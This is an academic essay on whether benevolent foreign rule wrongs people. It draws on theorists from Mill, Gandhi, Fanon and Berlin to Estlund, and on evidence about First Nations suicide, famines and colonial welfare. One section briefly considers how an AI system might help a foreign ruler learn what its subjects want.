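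Renzo says that people who lack a commitment to deciding together are not members of the political community, even if they hold its passport. On this view, if someone colonized France, its politically indifferent citizens would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonialism. The view avoids claiming that everyone in a country shares a will. But Mill warned that good despots make their subjects indifferent to public affairs, and a foreign ruler who did so would gradually reduce the number of people who suffer that wrong.

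Minorities concentrated in one area are harder cases. In 1921 most Irish people wanted to leave the United Kingdom, but the majority in the north-east wanted to stay. These unionists had a territory, political organizations and a settled refusal to affirm an Irish state, so they seem to meet Stilz's conditions for a claim of their own. But Fermanagh and Tyrone, two of the six counties that became Northern Ireland, had nationalist majorities who could make the same kind of claim against the new border. Stilz treats all such claims as pro tanto and would weigh them against the risk of civil conflict and the interests of other residents. That is sensible, but it means that showing a people has been wronged does not settle who should govern the whole territory.

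### A principle that served empires

Imperial statesmen also used the idea of self-determination, which these accounts treat as naturally opposed to empire. *Colonial Genealogies of National Self-Determination* (Menge 2022) draws on the political theorist Adom Getachew's argument that Woodrow Wilson, the American president, and Jan Smuts, the South African leader, made self-determination a principle that varied by race. Wilson thought other peoples might become capable of governing themselves after enough development, while Smuts thought Africans never would in the European sense. The League of Nations formally recognized that the peoples under its mandates had rights, but in practice an imperial power could satisfy these rights by signing treaties with weak local rulers.

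Even independent members of the League could come under supervision. After allegations of slavery in Liberia, an international commission recommended replacing the country's native district commissioners with Americans or Europeans and opening its economy to foreign trade.

White settlers used the principle of self-determination to keep people out. In 1918 the governments of the British Empire declared that each of its communities should have complete control over the composition of its population. The declaration did not mention race, but Smuts told his colleagues that South Africa's white minority feared letting in more people who were not white. Menge points out that philosophers now defend a state's right to exclude immigrants in similar terms, and often cite decolonization to show how much self-determination matters.

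This history does not refute Stilz or Renzo. People have misused most good principles, and neither philosopher thinks that some races are unfit to govern themselves. Menge argues only that the principle of self-determination has lost its "default authority", so that philosophers may no longer assume it without defending it. It is fair to ask this of anyone who infers from the justice of Algerian independence that France may close its borders to Algerians. Stilz and Renzo base their defence on individuals' interest in shaping their common life, but it is incomplete until they can explain why white South Africans in 1918 were not entitled to decide as a people while they excluded most of the country's inhabitants. An obvious explanation is that settlers have no claim to self-determination if they exercise it by denying it to the people they rule.

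Some critics want to give up the principle of self-determination altogether. Joseph Massad surveys settler colonies that offered indigenous peoples limited self-rule while keeping effective control of land and resources. *The Continued (if Limited) Emancipatory Potential of Self-Determination* summarizes and disputes his argument. But anti-colonial leaders after 1945 used the same principle to demand more. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, two of the statesmen Getachew studies, thought ending foreign rule would not be enough while the international economy kept their countries dependent.

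## Humiliation, recognition and the psychological harms of being ruled

In 1905 Lord Curzon, the British viceroy of India, split the province of Bengal in two. He said it was too large for one administration, a reasonable concern since nearly 80 million people lived there. Bengalis petitioned against the plan, but he went ahead. Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer in South Africa, later complained about the viceroy's attitude as well as his decision. Gandhi wrote that Curzon had used insulting language and took it for granted that Indians "could only prattle".

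Stilz and Renzo object that foreign rulers take decisions away from people who have an interest in making them. Gandhi objected to the low opinion of Indians that Curzon had acted on. Other anti-colonial writers also described such opinions and how living under them affects people. If all alien rule humiliates people in this way, then even a benevolent ruler does so.

### English rule without the Englishman

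Gandhi wrote *Hind Swaraj* in ten days in November 1909, on a ship from England to South Africa. His own English version, *Indian Home Rule* (Gandhi, 1910), is a dialogue between an Editor, who speaks for him, and an impatient Reader who wants the British out of India. The Editor describes something close to benevolent alien rule. He asks whether, if the English stopped taking India's money, became gentle and gave Indians responsible posts, their presence would still be harmful. The Reader calls the question useless, like asking whether a tiger would make good company if it changed its nature.

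His answer is a fair comment on British conduct, but it doesn't explain what he would object to if that conduct improved. When the Editor asks what he wants instead, he describes an India with its own flag, army and navy that keeps the English constitution. The Editor replies that this would be "English rule without the Englishman".

Gandhi thought that a people could still live under an alien system after the last foreign official had left. He meant modern civilization, which he believed had made bodily comfort the purpose of life and was ruining England too. He did not think the English were bad people, and in his preface he imagined that they might become "Indianised" if Indians returned to their own traditions. So the foreignness of the rulers mattered less to him than to most critics of alien rule.

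Gandhi also held Indians partly responsible for their situation. He argued that they had given India to the English by welcoming the East India Company's trade and asking for its help in their princes' quarrels. For the same reason, he thought, nobody could hand Home Rule back to them. He wrote in his conclusion that each person would have to take it for himself, and that what others obtained for him would still be foreign rule.

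This goes too far if it means that borrowed institutions are always alien. India's post-independence constitution owes a good deal to British models, but Indians debated it for almost three years and adopted it themselves. Calling the result English rule overlooks that choice, which the Reader had wanted them to have.

### Preferring to be misgoverned by one's own

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin observed that a citizen of a newly independent country may mind rude treatment by one of his own officials less than he minded a just and well-meaning administrator from outside. Berlin thought this made sense because people want recognition as well as good treatment.

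Berlin argued that people's sense of themselves depends partly on how others see them. Someone who is never treated as a responsible adult may come to doubt that he is one. Oppressed nations and classes therefore often want others to recognize that they have a will of their own, and resent being guided "with however light a hand". Berlin took from Kant the idea that paternalism is the worst despotism. It may be far less oppressive than a brutal tyranny, but it insults people who want to run their lives according to their own purposes, whether or not those purposes are wise.

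But Berlin refused to call this wish for status a wish for liberty. Liberty, as he understood it, means keeping others from intruding or imposing their authority, whereas people who want status want solidarity and mutual understanding. If status counted as liberty, a native dictator who gave his people status could claim to have liberated even those he imprisoned. Berlin admitted that status and liberty are closely related, because a group under outside control can't give its members the standing they want, and he thought it shallow to dismiss the wish as a confusion. His argument helps explain a complaint against kind foreign rulers, but it does not imply that people become freer whenever a native ruler replaces a foreign one.

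Wanting status does not give anyone a right to it. Many white Rhodesians felt humiliated when majority rule came in 1980, but they had no valid complaint about losing their privileges. To show that foreign rulers wrong people by humiliating them, a critic must show that the rulers deny those people a status they have a right to.

Berlin also said that only members of a person's own society can give him the recognition he wants. If so, it is puzzling that a foreign administrator's opinion matters to him at all. It may matter because rulers influence how their subjects see each other, by deciding who gets the good jobs and whose language children must learn at school.

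### Fanon on being made inferior

Frantz Fanon, whom Renzo cites on the camp at Berrouaghia, had described something like this in his first book, *Black Skin, White Masks* (Fanon, 1967), originally published in 1952. He grew up in Martinique, then a French colony, and trained as a psychiatrist in France. The book argues that black people feel inferior because they live in a society that has made them inferior. Fanon wrote that people in Martinique constantly compared themselves with each other, asking who was less intelligent, less respectable or blacker. He thought white people were trapped too, because they had to keep up their belief in their own superiority.

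Fanon describes two black men he knew. One, a medical student, was convinced that white colleagues and patients would never accept him as a doctor. He finally joined the army as a medical officer but refused to serve in the colonies or in a colonial unit, because he wanted to command white men. The other, a customs inspector at a port in mainland France, was very harsh with travellers because, he said, they would otherwise despise him.

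These are a clinician's observations and do not show how common such feelings were. They also concern racism more than foreign government. The customs inspector exercised the authority of the French state rather than living under a foreign official, and black Americans suffered similar contempt from their fellow citizens. A foreign ruler might in principle govern people without regarding them as a lower race. Martinique became a French department in 1946, and its people already had the vote, so if Fanon was right about how they felt in 1952, equal citizenship does not quickly undo this kind of damage.

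Fanon also doubted that a ruler could repair the damage by generously declaring people equal. In *The Black Man and Hegel*, a part of the same book, he started from Hegel's idea that people become sure of their own worth only when someone they recognize recognizes them in return. Hegel thought they gained this certainty through a struggle in which they risked their lives. Fanon believed that black people in the French colonies had missed the struggle because their masters had simply decided to free them. The former slave said thank you, but remained unsure whether the white man really saw him as an equal. Fanon thought the former slave would almost have welcomed an open insult, since he could then have fought back. He contrasted him with black Americans, who had to fight for their rights.

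Mill also believed that people must win their own freedom, but his reason was that freedom supplied by foreigners would not last. Fanon's objection would apply even if it lasted for centuries. When a master grants his slaves equality, he is still the one deciding their status, and they may still think of it as something he gave them.

The history is less simple than Fanon makes it. In May 1848 the slaves of Martinique revolted, and the governor proclaimed abolition before the decree from Paris arrived. Fanon's argument partly survives, because people can forget a struggle or credit someone else for it. He mentions the many statues that show a white France caressing the hair of a grateful freed slave. But the revolt suggests that struggle is not enough to secure recognition. Haitians defeated a French army and declared independence in 1804, yet France recognized their state only in 1825, and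 demanded a huge indemnity in return.

### What ruling does to the rulers

In *The Colonizer and the Colonized*, the Tunisian writer Albert Memmi (1957) thought that colonialism assigned roles to people regardless of their character. In his account, a European who moved to a colony enjoyed higher pay and better treatment than the natives. Even if he sympathized with them and rejected colonialism, he kept these privileges and rarely felt at home in their movement. He could stop being a colonizer only by leaving.

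A European who accepted his privileges knew he had not earned them, so he praised his own culture and found fault with the natives. Memmi's example is laziness, which colonizers attributed to their subjects everywhere from Liberia to Laos. The charge was convenient because it appeared to explain both why the colonizers were rich and why the natives were poor. The colonized often tried at first to become like the colonizers, and turned to revolt when the colonizers would not accept them.

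A benevolent ruler could remove some of the harms Memmi describes by paying everyone equally and opening every post to natives. The rest would remain however kind the officials were, because their authority would still come from a foreign government and not from the people they governed.

The poet and politician Aimé Césaire, also from Martinique, was more interested in what colonizing did to the colonizer, and argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1955) that it brutalized him. To ease his conscience, the colonizer got used to seeing the colonized as animals and treating them like animals, and so became something of an animal himself. Césaire called this a "boomerang effect", and saw Nazism as the use in Europe of methods Europeans had long accepted in the colonies.

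This is incomplete as an explanation of Nazism. Britain and France had much larger empires than Germany, which had lost its colonies after the First World War, and neither produced a regime like Hitler's. The argument is more plausible as an account of what happens to soldiers and officials who mistreat people every day. It gives citizens of the ruling country a reason to oppose empire for their own sake, but it does not apply directly to a benevolent ruler, who would have done less wrong. Even under such a ruler, officials who spend their careers making decisions for other adults could easily fall into the milder habit of thinking of them as children.

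### The nonautonomy assumption

This way of seeing people is the nonautonomy assumption, which Agrawal and Buchanan consider the fundamental wrong of colonialism. They argue that it supported the other serious wrongs, the worst of which were severe economic injustice and humiliation. If people are assumed to be unable to manage their own affairs, someone who takes over their land might claim to be managing it for them, and someone who beats them might claim to be disciplining them.

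They accept that taking away collective self-determination was also a serious wrong, but they think denying that people could run their own lives was a more basic one. They therefore argue that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo, by concentrating on political institutions, fail to convey how deeply colonialism humiliated people and how long it damaged their view of themselves.

Weltman's reply that those three were asking a different question also applies to this criticism. But he also thinks Agrawal and Buchanan answer their own question wrongly, because some clearly wrongful colonialism began without the assumption.

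Weltman gives three examples. When James I of England chartered colonies in Virginia, his aims included taking a fifth of any gold and silver and keeping out rivals such as Spain. The charter called the inhabitants savages but treated them as capable of doing business, since it allowed the colonists to issue coins for trading with them. The ruler of Algiers struck the French consul in the face, and France used this as a pretext to invade Algeria in 1830. Weltman points out that the blow would have been less of an insult if the French had thought of Algerians as children. Japan colonized Korea largely to protect itself and gain international standing. Its colonial government treated Koreans as potential Japanese citizens, which annoyed Japanese settlers who saw them as barbarians.

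None of these examples is decisive. One can sell things to people without believing that they can govern themselves. The French could have held the ruler of Algiers responsible for his actions and still thought his subjects incapable of replacing him with anything better. And calling Koreans potential citizens implied that they were not yet fit to be actual ones. But the examples make it doubtful that the assumption came first. The colonizers wanted gold, security or prestige, and would probably have wanted them whatever they thought of their subjects' abilities.

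Memmi's account suggests that the assumption may often have been more a product of colonial rule than its source. In his view, colonizers formed a low opinion of the natives because they needed to justify privileges they already had. Agrawal and Buchanan could accept this and still say that the assumption did the most to keep the other wrongs going, since it could prolong them by excusing them even if it did not cause them.

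Saeed (2024), in *So, what's wrong with colonialism?*, reaches a conclusion close to theirs. Saeed argues that colonialism was founded on an epistemic injustice, meaning a wrong done to people as knowers. Colonizers assumed that some human beings were unequal, and denied the traditions and ways of life of those they ruled. Saeed argues that massacres and seizures of land would not have happened so readily without this injustice, but does not claim that it caused colonialism, which had motives such as greed and the search for markets. This is more modest than the claim that every other wrong derives from the assumption of inequality, and Weltman's examples weaken it less.

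### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

Fanon and Memmi relied mainly on what they had seen and lived through. The psychologists Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), looked for a measurable connection between a community's control of its own affairs and its members' well-being. They used coroners' records of suicides from 1987 to 1992 in the 196 First Nations bands, or indigenous communities, of British Columbia. Among Native people aged 15 to 24, there were about 108 suicides a year per 100,000, compared with 24 among all young people in the province.

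Their theory was about people's connection to their future selves rather than about insults. They believed that people protect their own lives because they feel this connection, and that adolescents can lose it while their identities are changing. A living culture helps to preserve it, but Canadian governments had banned indigenous religious practices, suppressed languages and taken children from their families. Chandler and Lalonde therefore expected fewer suicides in bands that had worked to restore their culture and regain control of their affairs.

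They recorded which of six markers of such efforts each band had. A band counted as self-governing if it had won considerable legal, economic and political independence within its traditional territory. The markers for public services were rougher. They judged control of fire services, for example, largely by whether the band owned the equipment. For every marker, the suicide rate was lower in the bands that had it.

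| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year, bands with the marker | Bands without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early efforts to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Bands with none of the markers had a rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides.

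The gap for self-government is large, but it depends on very few deaths. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing bands, so a rate of 18.2 means about two of the study's 97 deaths. If suicides had occurred in proportion to population, there would have been about twelve in these bands. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but a few suicides misrecorded as accidents or assigned to the wrong band could change it considerably.

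Chance could explain why 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides, which Chandler and Lalonde emphasized as a sign that some communities were protecting their young people. If 97 deaths fell at random on 196 bands of equal size, about 119 bands would have none. The differences they also reported between larger groupings of bands are better evidence that the risk really varied.

In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study for 1993 to 2000. Suicide rates were again lower in bands that had each of the original markers, and also in those where women held most council seats or the band controlled child and family services. Poverty did not seem to explain the pattern. A combined measure of income sources, employment, education and housing correlated only weakly with suicide (0.11), and the correlation was not statistically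 significant. These results give some support to the original finding, but the measures of poverty were rough, and the repeat was not an independent test because the same researchers did it in the same province.

The follow-up also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of self-government. No band had that marker alone, and all but two of the self-governing bands had at least five of the others. Lower suicide rates might therefore have come from better local clinics or from the schools. A band also needs trusted leaders and good organization to negotiate successfully with two governments, and a community with these strengths may have fewer suicides anyway. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledged in 1998 that some unknown third factor might explain both self-government and lower suicide rates. An observational study like theirs can show that the two occur together, but to show that one produces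 the other, researchers would need something like a comparison of similar bands before and after some gained control.

Even if the effect were proven, it would not settle whether benevolent alien rule is wrong. Canada's treatment of First Nations was far from benevolent, so the study cannot separate the harm of being ruled by outsiders from the harm of being ruled badly by them. And if outside control endangered people's lives, a benevolent ruler would have a strong reason to give it up.

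### Is the insult part of the rule?

Much of the humiliation that Fanon and Memmi described came from open contempt, lower pay and closed careers, all of which a benevolent ruler would end. Saeed distrusts setting such abuses aside, because philosophers who strip away colonialism's violence to find its essence may make the violence seem incidental. That is a real danger in describing colonial history, but someone offering to govern people kindly will say that the violence was incidental, and that claim needs an answer.

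*On Relational Injustice* argues that colonialism was wrong even if it brought more benefits than harms, because of the unequal relationship it created. That relationship might be insulting however politely the ruler behaves. If a foreign government stays after the people it rules asks it to leave, it may believe that the people is mistaken about its own good, which is a polite form of the nonautonomy assumption, or that the people's wishes do not settle the matter. The Swedes in Valentini's example seem to hold something like the second view. They do not doubt the Canadians' abilities and even give them the vote, but it does not occur to them that they have to ask before ruling. The Canadians might reasonably feel insulted, as a woman might if her children sold her house without asking her, even at an excellent price.

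However, a foreign government may refuse to leave because a majority would massacre a minority as soon as it did. It would then be protecting some people from others, and need not think anyone incapable of managing his own life. A foreign administration can also begin without a low opinion of the people it rules. The United Nations governed East Timor from 1999 to 2002, after militias backed by the Indonesian army had destroyed much of the country. Someone could support this because the civil service had collapsed, without believing that the Timorese were unable to govern themselves. The Timorese had just voted for independence, and the administration was there to prepare for it.

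So the insult belongs to alien rule that people have refused and that the rulers justify by saying they know better, not to all alien rule. Defenders of benevolent alien rule, from Mill onwards, have usually justified it this way. They might answer that the rulers sometimes do know better, and that acting on the truth cannot be an insult. But an accountant who tells his neighbour that he handles his money badly may be right, and need not be insulting him. If he then takes control of the neighbour's bank account, he is treating him as a child, even if the investments do well.

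## Does superior competence defeat the instrumental case for self-government?

Many defenders of self-government make instrumental arguments for it, because they expect people to manage their own affairs better than outsiders would. The obvious objection is that an outsider with enough skill might get better results. Mill used at least four such arguments, and the objection works better against some of them than others.

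### What an outsider's skill can match

Mill argued that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for those interests themselves, even when their rulers mean well. When he wrote in 1861, most British working men had no vote. He thought that Parliament sincerely wanted to help them, but he doubted that even one leading member of either House saw any merit in the workers' side of a strike. Skilful foreign rulers could correct some of this ignorance by sending out investigators and inviting complaints. But they might still not care about the interests they had overlooked, and the people concerned could not make them care. A native ruling class that shuts everyone else out of power has the same fault, so this is really an argument for giving everybody a share in government.

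Greater skill helps foreign rulers most in gaining local knowledge. The foreign officials Mill described learned slowly and trusted the wrong informants, but a better administration could master the language, keep good statistics and stay for decades. A minister in the capital of a large country may know less about a remote province than a conscientious foreigner who lives there. Still, people hide things from rulers they distrust, such as how much grain they have stored. They may also not know what they want until they have talked about it. According to a book extract in ThePrint, Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, counts the formation of values among the functions of a free press. Sen thinks, for example, that families in the Indian state of Kerala became smaller largely because people discussed the matter, without coercion. A foreign ruler could permit such discussions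 but could not hold them on the people's behalf.

A ruler whom people can remove has a reason to serve them that does not depend on kindness. Mill thought that responsibility to anyone other than the governed was as likely to do harm as good. Skill does not replace the threat of removal, because it makes rulers better at getting what they want without changing what they want. Outsiders can have other reasons to govern well, such as professional pride or fear of a revolt. The people may even be able to remove them, as with the podestà of Genoa, and then the argument favours them over a native king who cannot be removed.

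Mill's remaining argument was that governing develops people's abilities. An outsider could set up schools and local councils, but a more skilful outsider would find it harder to leave any important decision to the learners, because it could nearly always see a better one. A flying instructor has the same difficulty, but expects the pupil to fly alone one day. It is less clear how much most citizens learn from voting every few years.

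### A worked example

An invented example shows how a ruler's skill and aims combine. Suppose a government achieves its aims with probability p, and those aims match the people's with probability a. Success is worth +1 to the people if the aims match and −1 if they don't, and failure is worth 0. The government then helps the people with probability pa and harms them with probability p(1 − a), so its expected benefit to them is pa − p(1 − a) = p(2a − 1).

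| Government | p | a | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Foreign | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Foreign, never fails | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Foreign, level with home | 0.9 | about 0.77 | 0.48 |

The foreign government succeeds 50 per cent more often than the home government but does the people much less good. More skill would barely help, since it would score only 0.20 even if it never failed. To do as much good as the home government, it would need its aims to match the people's about 77 per cent of the time. If they match less than half the time, the people would be better off with a less skilled foreign government.

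The formula can also favour the foreigners. If a home government had the same good aims but achieved them only one time in five, it would score 0.16, slightly less than the foreign government's 0.18. Some home governments also have bad aims. A native dictator who governs for his family, for example, may have an a well below 0.6.

The comparison changes over time if nobody can remove the foreign ruler. Suppose the ruler starts very well, with p at 0.9 and a at 0.85, and scores 0.63 in the first year. Then a falls by 0.02 a year, perhaps because a new party takes office in the ruling country, or because the people come to want different things and the ruler does not notice. In the sixth year the foreign ruler scores 0.45, less than the home government. By the end of the tenth year it has done less good in total than the home government would have done. From the nineteenth year, when a falls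 below one half, it does more harm than good.

The home government stays at 0.48 only because the example assumes that voters replace it when its aims drift. Real voters are often slow to notice, and a foreign ruler's aims might just as well improve. But a people that can remove its rulers can end a bad period early instead of waiting for it to pass, as it would have to under the foreign ruler.

The example simplifies by treating a people as having a single set of aims and by counting it as a benefit to give people what they want, even when they are mistaken. A defender of foreign rule could say that the ruler should serve people's real interests instead. That changes what *a* measures, but the ruler's aims can diverge from those interests as easily as from people's wishes.

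### Famine and accountability

Famine is a good test of whether removable rulers govern better, because almost everyone wants to avoid it and modern governments can usually prevent it. Sen claimed in *Development as Freedom*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that people often starve because they cannot afford food, even when there is enough of it, and that a government can save them quite cheaply by offering them paid work. Rulers who face elections, an opposition and a critical press have good reason to do so.

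The Bengal famine of 1943, which Sen witnessed when he was nine, killed about 3 million people under British rule. Japan had conquered Burma, which had exported rice to Bengal, and wartime spending pushed the price of rice beyond what many labourers could pay. Bengal had an elected provincial government, but its powers were limited, and ministers in London decided how many ships to spare for grain. In August *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying. Relief improved that autumn, after a new viceroy brought in the army. Sen's critics argue that he underestimated how short of rice Bengal was. But if the shortage was severe, the decision whether to send grain mattered even more, and the ministers who made it were not accountable to Bengalis.

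The British record was better in the years before 1943. World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), by the famine researcher Alex de Waal, counts five famines in India since 1899, none of them between 1906 and 1943. British officials had drawn up detailed rules for famine relief in the 1880s, and competent administration may well have prevented famines for a generation. But when the war changed the government's priorities, Bengalis had no way to reverse that decision.

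India gained independence and democracy at almost the same time, so its later record cannot show which of them mattered more. The Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961 suggests that democracy did, because the famine killed nearly 30 million people under a native government that nobody could vote out.

Sen claimed that democracies prevent famines, but he did not claim that only democracies do. His claim is therefore consistent with the Crooked Timber piece's objection that the only African country to avoid famine entirely since independence was Kenya, which had not been a democracy. The Indian state of Bihar is a more serious problem for him. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer 2007) calculates from official figures that between 50,000 and 175,000 more people than usual died there in 1966 and 1967, though the figures are unreliable.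 The state government refused to declare a famine before an election. It lost, and its successor declared one. Much of the food that then arrived came from the United States.

Plümper and Neumayer think that even an elected government can gain by doing nothing about a famine. Relief costs other voters money, through taxes or dearer food, so if the victims are few, helping them may lose more support than it wins. They tested this on 130 countries between 1972 and 2000, and found that famine deaths occurred in democracies but tended to be lower there. In De Waal's data, most of the deadliest famines likewise struck where governments restricted free expression. He thinks the exceptions occurred partly because some governments lacked the means to act, as arguably in Malawi, and partly because some victims belonged to politically weak minorities. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer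 and more peaceful, which may account for some of the difference.

If elected governments neglect small groups of voters, a people may be in danger even when it has a vote in a larger state. Ireland had about a sixth of the seats in the House of Commons when blight destroyed its potatoes in 1845, though few Irish people could vote. About a million people died in the famine that followed. Hechter (2021), in *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine*, compares it with the famine in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, which killed millions. The British government believed in free markets and the Soviet government had abolished them, so neither ideology can explain both disasters. Hechter points out that food left both countries while their peasants starved. Although he thinks foreigners can earn the right to govern, he blames both famines on the indifference of alien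 rulers in London and Moscow.

Two cases chosen because famine occurred cannot show how often alien rule leads to famine. The blight also reached Belgium and the Netherlands, which governed themselves and lost far fewer people, though their poor depended less on potatoes. Historians disagree about how many Irish lives an export ban would have saved, since by 1847 Ireland was importing more grain than it exported. Hechter says only that native rulers "might" have done more. He adds that they can choose bad policies, as independent Ireland did when it restricted trade and foreign investment for decades.

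Hechter thinks alien rulers govern well when they benefit from it, for example when a valuable territory could credibly threaten to leave. He suggests that London might have been more generous to the Irish if it had still feared a French invasion of Ireland, as it had in the 1790s. But he concedes that Stalin's fear of losing Ukraine may have made Soviet policy there harsher. A threat to leave can give a ruler a reason to crush people as well as a reason to please them, whereas an election normally gives only a reason to please them.

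### What makes the expert the boss?

The American philosopher David Estlund argues that a foreign government would not gain the right to govern even if it overcame these problems and would govern better. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he points out that doctors know more about medicine than their patients, but that their right to operate comes mainly from the patients' consent. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that knowing best is enough to put someone in charge. In Cato Unbound (2006), he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and accused the economist Bryan Caplan of committing the fallacy by reasoning that economists know best and should therefore have more votes.

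Estlund explained in *On Bosses* (2006) that he did not mean the question rhetorically, because it sometimes has a good answer. A jury is one such case. People should normally respect its verdict even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the truth. Fairness alone would not give a verdict this authority, since a coin toss is also fair. The procedure must also be acceptable to all reasonable people. Estlund would ignore the objections of Nazis, but he thinks some objections count even when they are mistaken.

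Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund accepts that education helps people govern but replies that educated people may share biases that cancel the benefit. Even if a group of graduates had the right balance of race, class and sex, a reasonable person might still suspect them of sharing some other bias that nobody had thought to test for. Estlund was writing about voters in a single country, but the objection is stronger against a government drawn entirely from another one.

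Estlund's theory still leaves room for some foreign rule. He holds that if it would be wrong for people to refuse their consent to an authority, it can bind them as if they had consented. After a civil war has destroyed a country's hospitals and courts, its people might be wrong to refuse a year or two of competent foreign administration. They would then have a duty to obey it, as long as no reasonable person could object to it. This condition may be too demanding, because reasonable people can object to majority rule as well.

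One can also question whether experts would get better results. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that different rulers may have different options, so a mediocre choice from a good set can beat the best choice from a bad one. For example, people might accept food rationing from a government they elected but cheat a foreign one. The elected government's clumsy rationing scheme could then feed more people than the foreigners' excellent one.

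The American philosopher Jason Brennan agrees with much of what Estlund says and still defends rule by the knowledgeable. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, one that relies on conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Nobody should enforce their verdicts, even if the defendants are guilty. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to force important decisions on people when those who made them were incompetent or morally unreasonable. He applies this to voters, who have little reason to inform themselves because a single vote rarely matters. He would restrict the vote to competent citizens, perhaps through an exam. He concedes that the exam would fail Estlund's test, since reasonable people would disagree about its content, but considers this a smaller injustice than letting incompetent people rule.

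Brennan says he avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, which leaves open who should be. So a foreign power could use his principle to argue that a bad native government should lose power, but not that the foreign power should replace it. His exam would select the most competent voters within the country, and a people governed by its own best-informed members would still be governing itself. The principle also counts against colonial rule, because in Mill's account the British voters with the final say over India were very much like Brennan's ignorant jury.

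### A ruler that knows what everyone wants

Artificial intelligence might bring a ruler closer to Mill's all-seeing despot. Suppose a foreign government had an AI system that used people's conversations, complaints and purchases to learn what they wanted more accurately than their own politicians could.

Most of the objection from local knowledge would disappear, though people would still need to talk to each other to form some of their wishes. The system might predict their conclusions, but a prediction would not give them the reasons that would have persuaded them, so they might well reject a policy they would have chosen after a proper debate.

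The argument from removal would survive, and people would still need to be able to guard their own interests, because a ruler can know what people want without wanting them to have it. Ukrainian officials warned Moscow in 1932 that famine was coming, and Moscow did not respond. In the worked example, accurate knowledge would prevent the drift that occurs when the people's wishes change and the ruler fails to notice, but not the drift that occurs when the ruler's own aims change. It could even make neglect safer for the ruler by showing which groups it could ignore without trouble.

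People's abilities would probably suffer more than under Mill's despot. If the system could always predict what people would choose, a busy official would see little point in asking them, and they would get less practice making decisions together.

Estlund's question would also remain. A reasonable person could suspect the system of hidden biases, particularly if foreigners had built it. The ruler could try to address this doubt by publishing the system's predictions and holding votes to check them. A long run of accurate predictions would be good evidence that the system worked, but the ruler would still decide when to follow it.

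A home government could use the same technology. If it raised the home government's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, that government would score 0.64. The foreign government, with its p still at 0.9, would need an a of about 0.86 to match that. If foreigners had the technology and wanted the people to be well governed, they could offer it to the people's own government. Keeping it to themselves in order to remain the more competent rulers would be a reason to doubt their aims.

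## Did colonial rule improve welfare, and what would follow if it did?

European empires governed much of the world for long enough to leave some evidence about whether skilled outsiders govern better than the people themselves. People disagree fiercely about what it shows.

*The Case for Colonialism* (Gilley 2017), an essay by the political scientist Bruce Gilley in *Third World Quarterly*, argued that Western colonial rule had usually improved living conditions and that most people under it had accepted it as legitimate. Thousands of academics signed petitions against the essay, and fifteen of the thirty-four members of the journal's editorial board resigned. The journal withdrew the essay after threats of violence against the editor, but the withdrawal did not show whether Gilley was right. Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, made a more useful objection, that Gilley had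 defended colonialism by leaving out its worst atrocities.

The Oxford theologian Nigel Biggar made a more cautious case in *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* (2023). He admitted that the British Empire had done grave wrongs, including slavery, but denied that it was essentially racist, exploitative or violent. He also credited it with suppressing the slave trade in the nineteenth century. He did not try to calculate a net result because he thought the empire's goods and evils could not be measured on a common scale. The historian Alan Lester accused him of using evidence selectively and playing down the empire's racism and violence.

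Gilley's most detailed example is Guinea-Bissau, which fought Portugal for its independence from 1963 to 1974. He reports that rice production quadrupled under the Portuguese and then fell by more than half by 1980, and that life expectancy has risen less than half as fast since independence as it did in the late colonial period. These are serious failures, but comparing the periods before and after independence cannot separate the effects of independence from those of eleven years of war, which by Gilley's own figures displaced a quarter of the population. Portugal, then a dictatorship, shares the blame for the war because it refused to negotiate independence for any of its African colonies.

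Gilley infers that people accepted colonial rule because millions of them used colonial schools, worked for colonial governments and joined colonial armies. But people can fight in a government's war, or send their children to its schools, without agreeing that it should rule them. Gilley quotes a wartime governor of the Gold Coast, now Ghana, who thought it curious that people supposedly tired of British rule should volunteer to fight for Britain. In February 1948 some of those veterans marched towards the governor's residence with a petition, and the police shot three of them dead. The riots that followed hastened the colony's independence.

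Gilley's proposals for the future are milder than his title suggests, because he says that colonialism can return only with the consent of the colonized. He would like Western countries to run parts of weak states, such as public finances or criminal justice. The Solomon Islands did something similar in 2003, when its government invited an Australian-led mission that put foreign officials into its police and finance ministry. But the islands' parliament had authorized the mission and could end it. Such consent would answer most objections to foreign rule, but few of the colonies Gilley praises had the chance to give it.

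### Better than what?

Judging whether colonial rule improved welfare requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Gilley recognizes this difficulty and complains that the best-known research compares types of colonial rule with each other. He suggests looking at countries without a significant colonial history and lists eight, but three of them were colonies. Spain governed Guatemala for about three centuries, France ran Haiti as a slave colony, and Italy held Libya until the Second World War. The other five are not a random sample. Ethiopia and Thailand stayed independent partly because their rulers could fight or bargain with Europeans, and capable rulers may have helped their economies in other ways.

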